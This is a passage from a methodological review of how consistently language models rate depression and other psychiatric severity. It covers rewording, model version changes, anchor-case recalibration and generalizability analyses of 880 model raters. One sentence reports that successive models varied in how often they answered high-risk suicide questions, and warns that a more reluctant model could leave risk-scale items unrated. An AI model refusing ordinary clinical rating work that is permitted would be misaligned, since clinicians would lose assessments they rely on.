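Differences between languages may be much larger for small models. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026), models judged which of two simulated people was more severely depressed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 84% of the time in English and 45% in Bengali, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o-mini was right 95% and 92% of the time. The study adapted its simulated people by nationality and language, so some of these gaps may come from the dialogues rather than the models' ability to read them.

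### When a score should change

Stability under rewording is desirable only when the meaning stays the same, and small changes in wording can matter a great deal in psychiatry. For example, "I've been taking my pills" and "I've been saving my pills" differ by one word, but only the second should worry a clinician.

Some models' ratings have shifted less than people's when a small rewording changed a text's meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short moral scenarios by altering a few words in each. In one, a man cuts off a village elder's beard to shame him, and in the new version he does it to shave him. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.9 to −3.8. Across all the scenarios, ratings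 of the original and altered versions correlated at 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 70B's correlation was somewhat closer to people's, at 0.80.

These models are older and the task was moral judgment, so newer models may well respond to the saved pills. But the result is another reason not to rely on a model alone to decide whether two wordings are equivalent, since it may miss a word that changes the meaning.

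Even a careful paraphrase of a patient's account can remove clinical information. Someone with psychosis may speak in a disorganized way, which is itself a symptom. A tidied version would keep the facts but not this symptom, so a lower severity score would be correct. Automatic transcription can have the same effect. Clinicians should therefore check reworded accounts for how the patient speaks as well as what the patient reports.

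Translation is harder to judge. Xu and Hu point out that people in China may express depression more through physical complaints, so some differences between languages could reflect culture instead of error. That argument would be stronger if Chinese speakers had written the posts, but the posts were translated from English, and it is hard to see why the same description of severe depression should count as milder in Chinese.

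A fair test would therefore include some rewordings that clinicians agree should leave the rating unchanged and some that they agree should change it. If a model changes its rating for 5% of the first kind and 60% of the second, it is responding mostly to meaning. If the figures are 5% and 8%, it is missing most of the changes that matter, so its stability is no reason to trust it.

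## Changing the model version or the software around it

A clinic can keep its instructions word for word and still get different scores in September than it would have in March, because another part of the rater configuration has changed. Often the provider makes the change, and the clinic may not know about it.

| What changes | How the clinic would find out | Does a fixed version name prevent it? |
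|---|---|---|
| The weights, the numbers a model learned in training | A new name, or a changelog entry if the name stays the same | Yes |
| Safety training, which affects what a model declines to answer | Missing or evasive answers | Yes, because it is part of the weights |
| Instructions or filters that the provider adds | Often it wouldn't | No |
| Numerical precision, chips and inference software (the program that runs the model) | Only if the clinic runs the model itself | No |
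| The settings that the provider accepts | An error message | No |
| Withdrawal of the old version | Advance notice | No |

Instructions that a provider adds can change a model's ratings considerably. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference and counted how many they rated as acceptable. When Guo replaced the standing instructions in Anthropic's Claude Code program with a single line, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 57% of the papers instead of 82%. Claude Opus 5.5 gave all 24 papers the same ratings with either set of instructions.

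Safety training doesn't shift models' behavior in a steady direction either. *Beyond Simulations* put 30 questions about suicide to three successive OpenAI models. On the five that clinicians had classed as high risk, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. These were replies to users rather than ratings of patients, but a model that becomes less likely to answer questions about suicide could also leave items on a risk scale unrated.

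A model's numerical precision and the software that runs it can change its assessments, even when the model is nominally the same. In Baihan Lin's study, running one small model from a compressed file with different software changed a median of 21% of screening decisions.

Some settings are no longer available. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and doesn't return token probabilities. A clinic that validated a model at temperature 0, or scored it by averaging over the probabilities, can't use that configuration with these models.

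### What a version name fixes

Some model names are meant to point to different versions over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it four times between late June and late November 2026. Anthropic's naming is easier to get wrong because two names in the same format can work differently. The name "claude-sonnet-4-5" pointed to the latest dated copy of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" always refers to one fixed copy, as Anthropic explains in its documentation.

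The software around a model can change while the model's name stays the same. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI corrected a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, without renaming either model, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The fault might have affected how the models read a photographed questionnaire, but not a typed transcript.

One paper also reports a change in a date-stamped model version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect present in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs, which the paper attributes to an unannounced update. That may be right, but a fault in the testing software could also produce eight exact zeros.

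Even if a model name always refers to the same version, the provider will eventually withdraw that version. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. On 23 November 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would be retired 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it gave three months for the remaining GPT-4o versions, which are scheduled to shut down on 14 January 2027. It will also shut down whisper-1, its hosted speech recognition model, on 26 February 2027, so some clinics will have to change how they transcribe interviews.

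Model withdrawals also affect research. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4, whose grades were almost perfectly repeatable in the study of student summaries, from its own service in June 2026. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. A clinic can avoid losing a model by running an open one on its own computers, but open models are usually less capable.

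### Why a new version is a new rater

Two versions of a model with nearly the same name can differ as much as two clinicians who trained in different places. The clearest measurements come from outside mental health. Guo compared Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly chosen paper submissions. The share rated on the "accept" side was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5, and no paper moved up.

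The two versions still ranked papers similarly. On a separate set of 57 papers, their rankings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version, but their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't help, as Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. If a depression rater changed in this way, a clinic's number of positive screens could suddenly drop with no change in its patients.

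A newer model version can be stricter or more lenient than the one before it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian school essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. In every pair, the two models differed in severity by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5.

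A shift in the average score is the easiest change to repair. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish it from a change in how cases rank and from a loss of resolution, where the new version stops telling cases apart. They found all three in models that scored research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was mainly more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could work. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each.

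For a patient who is followed over time, the observed change mixes recovery with any change in the instrument. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are her true severities on two dates, and $b_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{new}}$ are the average errors of the two versions, then

$$\text{observed change} = (T_2 - T_1) + (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}) + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose the woman in the example has a PHQ-8 total of 12 in March and 9 in September, and between the two assessments the model was replaced by a version that scores people 1.8 points lower on average. She has dropped below the cut-off of 10, but the new version could account for more than half of her apparent improvement.

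### Rater drift in clinical trials

Clinical trials have a similar problem with human raters, whose standards can drift over months. Trial organizers usually have raters score recorded interviews before the trial and again during it, and retrain anyone whose scores have moved away from the agreed ones.

Human raters tend to drift gradually and in different ways, so some of the drift cancels out in a large trial. A model update changes all the ratings at once, often in the same direction. But its effect is easier to measure, because the old and new versions can rate the same transcripts.

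A randomized trial is partly protected from a version change. If the same version rates both treatment groups at each visit, a constant shift in scores affects both groups equally and doesn't change the difference between them. But if the shift depends on severity, as it depended on quality with Gemma, the group that improved more would get a different shift, which would distort the comparison. The safest design is to store all the transcripts and have one version rate them at the end. A clinic that compares a patient's scores before and after treatment has no control group, so it needs to either rescore the transcripts this way or correct for the shift.

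### Successive versions on psychiatric cases

There is little direct evidence from mental health. Fong, Carollo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models Across Versions*, gave 46 real, anonymized psychiatric cases to gpt-3.5 and gpt-5.1. They presented each case in two formats with three prompts, and ran every combination three times. Two clinical psychologists scored each diagnosis as 1 if it matched the psychiatrist's, 0.5 if it was closely related and 0 if it was completely different.

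The newer model, gpt-5.1, did better, with average scores of 0.86 to 0.95 across the six combinations of format and prompt, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for gpt-3.5. The choice of prompt had a small effect on gpt-3.5 and no detectable effect on gpt-5.1, though Fong and colleagues note that scores so close to the maximum leave little room for one. A clinic that had tuned its prompts for the old model might therefore gain nothing from that work after an upgrade.

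The study's kappas, 0.69 for gpt-3.5 and 0.97 for gpt-5.1, measure how well the two psychologists agreed when they scored each model's diagnoses. Fong and colleagues don't report how often the two models gave the same patient the same diagnosis, and this can't be worked out from the accuracy scores. If gpt-3.5 were right about 79 patients in 100 and gpt-5.1 about 90, as the averages roughly suggest, the models could agree on as few as 69 patients or as many as 89.

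Other comparisons of model versions mostly test whether accuracy improved, not whether the new version agrees with the earlier one. Hanss and colleagues compared the exam scores of GPT-3.5 and its successors, and *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage* compared three GPT-4 models to find which was most effective at triage. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) discusses "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. An average gain in accuracy can hide these cases, even though the patients concerned get a worse assessment than before.

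An upgrade can bring a model's ratings closer to clinicians' on one judgment and move them further away on another. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* summarizes a 2023 study in which Levkovich and Elyoseph tested two versions of ChatGPT on invented patients. ChatGPT-3.5 underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt compared with mental health professionals, while ChatGPT-4 rated it about as they did. For suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT-3.5's risk ratings were close to the professionals' and ChatGPT-4's were higher.

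### Testing a new version on stored cases

Clinics can handle version changes by keeping a set of anchor cases, which are stored transcripts that every new version has to rate before the clinic relies on it. The example below uses invented numbers and follows a clinic that screens for depression with the PHQ-8.

The clinic stores 200 transcripts, with patients' consent, and a reference rating for each. The transcripts cover the whole range of severity and include many people near the cut-off. The clinic never publishes the transcripts, because a later model might learn them in training. Guo found that Claude Opus 5.5 could often name the first author of an already decided paper from its title alone, and it was right all 27 times it gave a name.

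Both versions then rate every transcript with the same instructions and the same number of runs. The old version rates them all twice, to show how much its ratings differ without an update. The clinic uses half of the transcripts to estimate a correction and the other half to check it.

Zhang and Yang propose two checks, before any averages are calculated, for problems that a correction can't fix. They would reject a new version if more than half of its scores fall on a single value. They advise rescoring old cases or keeping the old version if the two versions rank cases less consistently with each other than either does with itself on repeat runs. These thresholds are conventions, but the order of the checks makes sense. The invented version passes both checks.

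Next come the screening decisions on the 100 checking transcripts.

| | New version positive | New version negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version positive** | 36 | 14 |
| **Old version negative** | 2 | 48 |

The old and new versions agree on 84 of 100 patients, with a kappa of 0.68. The old version's two ratings agreed on 96, with a kappa of 0.92, so most of the disagreement comes from the update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, uses a simple measure of drift, the share of outcomes that changed, which is 16% here. It notes that a change isn't necessarily a failure, since the new answer may be better.

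The share flagged has fallen from 50% to 38%. To check whether the fall could be chance, the clinic applies McNemar's test, which uses only the 16 patients whose result changed. Without a real shift, each of them would be equally likely to gain or lose a flag, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 14 to 2 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The fall among ordinary patients would probably be smaller, because so many people in the anchor set are near the cut-off.

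On the other 100 transcripts, the new version's totals are 1.8 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.3. The gap is similar for mild, moderate and severe cases, so the same offset can be used for all three. Adding 1.8 to the new scores raises agreement on the checking transcripts to 91 patients and kappa to 0.82, with 47% flagged.

The correction brings scores back in line with the old version's, including its mistakes. According to the reference ratings, nine of the 14 patients who lost their positive screen had been false alarms and five were genuine cases. One of the two new positives was correct. Before correction, the new version was therefore right about ten of these 16 patients and wrong about six, a net gain of four over the old version. It would make sense to use the corrected scores for patients already in follow-up and to choose a new cut-off, based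 on the reference ratings, for new patients.

An offset also works much better for groups than for individuals. In Sunkavalli's essays, a correction based on 100 anchors removed almost all of a false 133-point decline in the average score, but disagreement about individual essays remained. If the differences between the clinic's two versions have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the gap for any one patient could plausibly range from 6.7 points lower to 3.1 points higher. For the woman who went from 12 to 9, the clinic should have the new version rate her March transcript too.

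The last step is a rule, fixed in advance, for when to repeat the test. A sensible one would require the full test whenever the model, instructions, settings, transcription program or inference software changes, and a smaller check every month in case something changes unannounced. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $\delta$ is the smallest shift that matters, the number of anchors needed to detect it 80% of the time is roughly

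$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With $s = 2.5$, detecting a one-point shift takes about 49 anchors, and 20 anchors are enough to detect a shift of about 1.6 points. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes with a probability of at least 86%, while the smallest change required about 100 essays.

Anchor cases can still understate the effect of a change on ordinary cases. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 placed 12.5% of the anchor proposals on opposite sides of the threshold, but 33% of the larger pool. The clinic should therefore run both versions on its new patients for a few weeks before switching. Sixty days' notice leaves time for this only if the anchor set already exists. Zhicheng Lin recommends archiving raw outputs along with the model version, date and settings. Once the old version is retired, those saved ratings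 are the only way to compare a new version with it.

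## How much of a score comes from the patient and how much from the rater

Suppose one model gives the invented woman a PHQ-8 total of 11, and another model with differently worded instructions gives her 6. The gap could come from the model, the wording or random variation between runs, and a study that varies only one of these can't show which matters most. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates all three effects together by dividing the variance in a set of scores among the people rated, the features of the rater, and combinations of the two.

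### Dividing up the variance

In the simplest suitable experiment, every model rates every patient several times with each wording. Person variance is the variation that arises because some patients score higher than others regardless of model or wording, and it is the part a clinic wants to measure. The table gives invented values for a depression score.

| Source | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
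| Person | Some patients score higher with every rater | 40 |
| Model | Some models score everyone higher | 20 |
| Person by model | Models rank patients differently | 10 |
| Wording | Some wordings raise everyone's score | 5 |
| Person by wording | Wordings rank patients differently | 5 |
| Run error | Scores vary between runs of one model and wording | 20 |

The last row also includes anything that the other rows don't explain. A real analysis would include a model-by-wording effect and a three-way combination, which are both zero here.

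Adding the same number to all of one model's scores can remove a model effect but not a person-by-model effect. If model A rates a man who keeps losing his temper above the woman, and model B rates her above him, the models will still rank the two people differently after the correction.

A clinic can average its scores over $n_m$ models, $n_w$ wordings and $n_r$ runs of each combination. This divides the model variance by the number of models, the wording variance by the number of wordings, and the run variance by the total number of runs. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives the formulas for this design. Relative error contains only what can change the order of patients:

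$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pw}}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pmw}}{n_m n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_m n_w n_r}.$$

Absolute error adds whatever moves everyone's score up or down:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_w}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mw}}{n_m n_w}.$$

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, the generalizability coefficient $E\rho^2$ and the dependability coefficient $\Phi$:

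$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\delta}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\Delta}.$$

The generalizability and dependability coefficients extend the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the intraclass correlation, respectively, to several sources of error at once. Researchers who only need to rank patients can use the generalizability coefficient, but a clinic that compares scores with a cut-off needs the dependability coefficient.

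### What repetition can't average away

The six variances in the example add up to 100, so a single run has a dependability of 40/100, or 0.40. Ten runs of the same model and wording reduce the run variance from 20 to 2 and leave everything else alone:

$$\Phi = \frac{40}{40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 2} = 0.49.$$

One run from each of four models with each of five wordings does much better:

$$\Phi = \frac{40}{40 + \frac{20}{4} + \frac{10}{4} + \frac{5}{5} + \frac{5}{5} + \frac{20}{20}} = 0.79.$$

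This design takes 20 runs instead of ten, but the extra runs aren't the reason for the improvement, as the table shows.

| Design | Runs per patient | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one wording | 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| One model, one wording | 10 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| One model, one wording | 20 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| One model, five wordings | 20 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Four models, five wordings | 20 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
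| Ten models, two wordings | 20 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Even an unlimited number of runs of one model and wording would reach only 0.50, because repetition does not reduce the 40 points of variance that come from the model and the wording. A clinic that tested only repeat-run agreement would miss this problem. Two sets of ten-run averages for the same patients would agree at 0.96, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The model's errors about particular patients recur in every run, so they look like real differences between patients.

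Kishore shows the same gap in simulated ratings of 120 requests written by language learners. Repeated runs of one configuration agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the dependability of a single run was only 0.67 when variation across models and wordings was included.

A clinic that uses only one model can treat it as fixed. The model's overall severity then no longer counts as error, and its mistakes about particular patients count as part of the score. In the example, ten runs with a fixed model have a dependability of 0.81 instead of 0.49. That figure is legitimate, but it describes how well the score reproduces this model's own average, including its mistakes. It also stops applying when the provider withdraws the model.

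### Eleven models and 189 interviews

Baihan Lin applied the theory to real depression interviews in October 2026. The 189 participants had filled in the PHQ-8 and then talked to an animated interviewer, which a human operator controlled from another room. Fifty-seven of them (30.2%) screened positive based on their own answers.

The 880 raters came from crossing 11 open models with the choices that anyone setting up such a system has to make. The setups used five wordings and gave the models either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation. The models answered in digits or in letters, with the letters in either order, and either rated the eight symptoms separately or gave one overall total. The score was either the most probable answer or the probability-weighted average. Lin registered the predictions and fixed the analysis code before comparing any rating with the questionnaires,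 then ran the same code once on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory, in which software ran the interviewer and produced the transcripts.

The variance analysis used the 330 raters that added up eight probability-weighted symptom ratings.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model by answer format | 15.8% |
| Person | 10.5% |
| Person by model | 8.1% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
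| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Model by wording | 4.2% |
| Person by wording | 0.3% |
| All other combinations | 17.5% |

The choice of model accounted for nearly three times as much variance as stable differences between participants. All the components that involve the participant add up to 31%, and the remaining 69% comes from the rater alone. In the 86 new interviews, the model accounted for 26.2% of the variance and the participant for 13.0%. Each participant gave only one interview, so the participant's share also includes anything specific to that day. The table has no row for runs because Lin read the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers.

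The person-by-wording share is tiny, which means that changing the wording moved most people's scores in the same direction by similar amounts. But three of the five wordings also changed the assessment policy. For example, one included an instruction to use indirect cues such as tone and avoidance. The 7.7% share for wording is probably higher than it would be for true paraphrases.

A single rater's score had a dependability of 0.11. Using all five wordings with one model raised it only to 0.13, while using all 11 models with one wording raised it to 0.32. Averaging over every model, wording and answer format gave a dependability of 0.55 and a generalizability coefficient of 0.85, so the average ranked people fairly reliably, but their absolute scores were less reliable. According to the published variance components, differences between models made up about 31% of the remaining absolute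 error, answer formats 22% and wordings 18%.

Human raters have done much better on comparable statistics. In *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, experts who scored simulated patients on the MADRS had a single-rater absolute agreement of 0.90, but there were few patients, so the confidence interval was wide (0.68 to 0.99). *Administering the MADRS by telephone or face-to-face* reports 0.65 for scores from two separate interviews, which is a harder test than rereading one transcript. Neither study is a fair comparison for the 880 raters, which include some that no clinic would choose.

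### Opposite decisions about the same person

The usual measure of a rater's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive screen gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 880 raters, 540 looked accurate by this measure, with an AUC of at least 0.70. Yet when Lin drew two of these 540 at random, they made opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants on average, both in the original interviews and in the new ones. Two raters that each flagged a random half of the participants would disagree on 50%.

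People well below the cut-off were also affected. On average, 35% of the 540 raters flagged participants who had reported few or no symptoms (a PHQ-8 total of 4 or less).

Raters can disagree this much and still have high AUCs because AUC depends only on how a rater ranks people. A typical configuration of Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.81, and a typical configuration of Mistral 7B had 0.80. Out of 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom would screen positive on the questionnaire, the Qwen rater would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30. The Mistral rater would flag 80 and miss one. Near the middle of the range, each extra point of average over-rating added about 13 flagged people per 100. Some of that relationship is built in, because the average score and the number of people above the cut-off are calculated from the same scores.

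Some of the choices that changed scores have no clinical meaning. With letter answers, A normally stood for "not at all" and D for "nearly every day". Reversing the letters left the interview and the symptom descriptions unchanged, but it shifted the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points across the models, and by 85 points in one. This is probably because small models tend to choose certain letters whatever they stand for. Digits worked better, with a median AUC of 0.78 for summed symptom ratings, against 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters.

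Technical changes also had large effects, beyond the switch to a compressed file and different software described earlier. In Lin's tests, replacing human transcripts with automatic ones changed a median of 5% of decisions, but up to 37% for some raters. A seemingly harmless upgrade from Llama 3.2 3B to the larger Llama 3.1 8B changed 73% of decisions.

### How many people, and which ones

Two raters can disagree because one flags more people, or because they flag different people. Lin separates the two with an identity. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares that raters A and B flag, then

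$$P(A \neq B) = |p_A - p_B| + 2\min\{P(\text{only A flags}),\ P(\text{only B flags})\}.$$

Suppose A flags 60 people out of 100 and B flags 25, and 20 people are on both lists. A alone flags 40 and B alone flags 5, so they disagree about 45 people. Even if all 25 of B's people were among A's 60, they would still disagree about 35, because A flags 35 more people than B. The other 10 disagreements arise because 5 of the people B flags are not on A's list.

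The 540 raters flagged different numbers of people, which made 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement unavoidable. Lenient raters flagged nearly everyone whom strict raters flagged, plus others. The raters may still disagree about who is most depressed, rather than differing only in their thresholds, because a strict rater's short list can fit inside a lenient rater's very long one even if they rank people quite differently.

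To test this, Lin had each rater select the same number of people as had screened positive on the questionnaire. Pairs of raters with adequate AUCs still disagreed on 18% of participants, compared with about 42% for two random lists of the same length. Each rater left out 30% of the people the other selected, so a clinic with a fixed number of assessment appointments would give about three in ten of them to different people if it switched raters.

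The two kinds of disagreement also affect different people. At the cut-off of 10, people with few or no symptoms accounted for almost half of the disagreement. When every rater filled the same number of places, raters disagreed about only 9% of those people, compared with 27% of people with totals of 10 to 14 and 25% of people with totals of 15 or more. Most of the remaining disagreement was about people who reported depression or came close to the cut-off.

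The table shows what happened when two raters were identical except for one choice. The figures are medians.

| Choice changed | Decisions changed at the cut-off of 10 | Decisions changed with equal numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall total instead of eight ratings | 24% | 15% |
| Unmentioned symptoms rated as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
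| Whole conversation instead of participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Psychiatrist persona | 7% | 8% |

The rule about unmentioned symptoms acts mostly like a stricter cut-off, while reversing the letters also scrambles the order of patients.

### Recalibrating with 40 patients

If most disagreement comes from raters flagging different numbers of patients, a clinic should be able to remove much of it by resetting each rater's cut-off. To do this, it needs questionnaire scores from some local patients to compare with the rater's. Lin simulated this by drawing 40 participants at random, keeping the raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 on those 40, and using the same 40 to set new cut-offs, which were then tested on the remaining 149 participants. The table gives averages over 200 such draws.

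| Rule for the new cut-off | Disagreement between raters | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (keep 10) | 40% | 61% | 83% |
| Subtract the rater's average over-rating | 18% | 75% | 39% |
| Match the share of positives among the 40 | 20% | 75% | 56% |
| Catch at least 80% of the positives among the 40 | 27% | 68% | 78% |

Matching the share of positives halved the disagreement and raised accuracy by 14 points, and it worked about equally well in the new interviews. The gain in accuracy is less impressive given that a program that flagged nobody would have been correct for 70% of these participants. Several rules also increased agreement by missing more cases. Subtracting the average over-rating left the typical rater catching only 39% of the positive screens, which would be a poor trade-off for a screening service.

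About one participant in five still got a different decision from a different rater. Disagreement was 22% with 20 labelled participants and 20% with 80, so more data made little difference. A new cut-off doesn't change how a rater ranks patients, so it can't settle disagreements about who is worse off. In generalizability theory, removing a rater's constant error can raise dependability only as far as the generalizability coefficient. For one of Lin's raters, dependability would rise from 0.11 to at most 0.37.

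Recalibration may not carry over to a new setting either. When Lin applied the corrections for average over-rating from the first set of interviews to the second, the median share of participants flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had screened positive. Cut-offs that matched the share of positives transferred better and flagged 37%.

Clearer instructions might partly correct a model's scores without labelled patients. In *ADAPTS* (2026), models that re-rated clinical interviews ranked patients much as experts did, but their scores were too high or too low overall. Stating the clinicians' scoring conventions in the prompt brought the scores closer to the experts'.

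Another approach is to send disputed cases to a person. Lin took the majority decision of the recalibrated raters and set aside participants when fewer than 80% of the raters agreed. Accuracy on the remaining 71% of participants was 86%. The cases set aside included nearly half of the positive screens, so a clinic would need enough staff to assess them. Single raters were already 83% accurate on the remaining participants, so most of the improvement came from removing the hard cases.

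### Which warning signs work without labels

A clinic with no questionnaire results can still check how consistent a rater is with itself. Internal consistency was useless for choosing among the 880 raters, although it correlated moderately with AUC among configurations of the same model (median 0.51). Agreement across the five wordings was more informative. Across all raters that summed symptom ratings, it correlated 0.71 with AUC, almost as strongly as agreement between runs did. Within models, the correlation was 0.67. The results in the new interviews were similar.

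Lin then tested a rule that picked, for each model, the configuration whose scores were most stable under rewording. In the new interviews, this configuration beat the model's median configuration for 9 of the 11 models. But a plain default, with the questionnaire's own wording, digit answers, the participant's words and probability-weighted scores, did about as well. The rule beat the default in five models, and its average AUC was 0.004 lower. Most of the rule's apparent success came from avoiding letter answers. Instability under rewording is a good reason to distrust a rater, but choosing the most stable one seems to gain little over a sensible default.

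### How much depends on which raters count

Lin used a deliberately broad grid, and the bad raters in it may account for some of the disagreement. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, typically flagged 99% of participants. Narrowing the grid reduces the disagreement.

| Raters included | Number | Disagreement at the cut-off of 10 | Disagreement with equal numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 880 | 44% | 27% |
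| AUC at least 0.70 | 540 | 40% | 18% |
| One default configuration per model | 11 | 32% | 25% |
| Clinically defensible settings | 44 | 31% | 21% |
| AUC, sensitivity and specificity all at least 0.70 | 75 | 12% | – |

The equal-numbers column covers only raters with probability-weighted scores. The defensible settings were either the questionnaire's or the psychiatrist's wording, digit answers, and summed, probability-weighted ratings. Lin applied these settings without looking at accuracy. Disagreement under them is probably the best guide to how much two careful clinics would disagree, and at 31% it is still high.

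The strictest set of 75 raters looks far better at 12%, but choosing them required the questionnaire results of the people being assessed. Raters who all have high sensitivity and high specificity must also flag similar numbers of participants. At least one of the 75 still disagreed with the rest on 53% of the participants.

Scores varied more between models than between patients even when Lin narrowed the grid, so the grid's breadth doesn't explain the result. The ratio of model variance to person variance was 2.8 in the full analysis, 2.4 with digit answers only and 3.0 with a single neutral setup. It ranged from 1.9 to 6.3 when Lin left out one developer's models at a time.

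The size of the models is a more serious limit. The largest had 21 billion parameters, because the licence for the interviews required local processing. Larger models ranked participants better, with a correlation of 0.82 between size and median AUC. The three largest still differed, typically flagging 14%, 33% and 24% of people, but this range is much narrower than 14% to 99%. Research on psychosis risk also suggests that small models are unusually poor raters. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, agreement with researchers' severity ratings rose from 0.18 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.74 for Llama 3.3 70B.

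Studies outside mental health have measured how much each source contributes to the variance in scores from larger commercial models. Among Sunkavalli's 12 essay graders, the essay accounted for 56.7% of the variance, the model for 16.7%, the essay-by-model combination for 14.3% and repeated runs for 7.8%. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), models from seven providers scored 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures. On average, the transcript accounted for 34.4% of the variance and the provider for 33.4%, leaving a remainder of 32.2%. The transcript's share was 74% for positive or negative tone but 13% for integrity.

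When Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated three of the measures with two models from September 2026, agreement between the models improved but remained incomplete. On a measure of management's clarity, the correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.73. With current models, the patient would therefore probably account for a good deal more than 10.5% of the variance, though differences between models seem unlikely to disappear for something as open to interpretation as depression.

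Lin's models also answered without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning might make different models' scores agree more, or it might make scores vary more between runs, as it did with Mixtral on the crisis-line chats. Nobody has repeated the full analysis with reasoning.

Using a self-report questionnaire as the standard weakens the results on accuracy and recalibration, since some participants may have under-reported their symptoms. It doesn't affect the variance shares or the disagreement among all 880 raters, because neither calculation uses the questionnaire. No clinicians rated these transcripts, so the 40% doesn't show that models disagree more than psychiatrists would. The psychiatrists who watched the same videotapes in 1971 also disagreed badly about some patients.

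### Planning models, wordings and runs

A clinic or research team can use a small pilot to decide how many models, wordings and repeat runs it needs. In the pilot, a few models rate perhaps 50 patients, using each of several checked wordings two or three times. The team then estimates the variances and puts them into the formulas for $\Phi$. With the invented variances, the design that reaches a dependability of 0.80 with the fewest runs has eight models use two wordings once each, for 16 runs per patient. A single model would not reach 0.80 with any number of runs.

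Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the sources of variance in a test of chatbot safety. Differences among three judging models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The variance shares describe an average over many answers, so a clinic that makes decisions about individuals would need to calculate its own.

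A pilot with few models gives a very rough estimate of how much models differ. In Kishore's simulation with three models, the estimated model variance was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Wordings are easier to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten that experts have checked for equivalence. A team that can't test enough models can treat its panel as fixed and make no claims about other models. The panel can also include human raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) found that combining human and model scores improved reliability on Chinese language exams, though the models it tested are now old.

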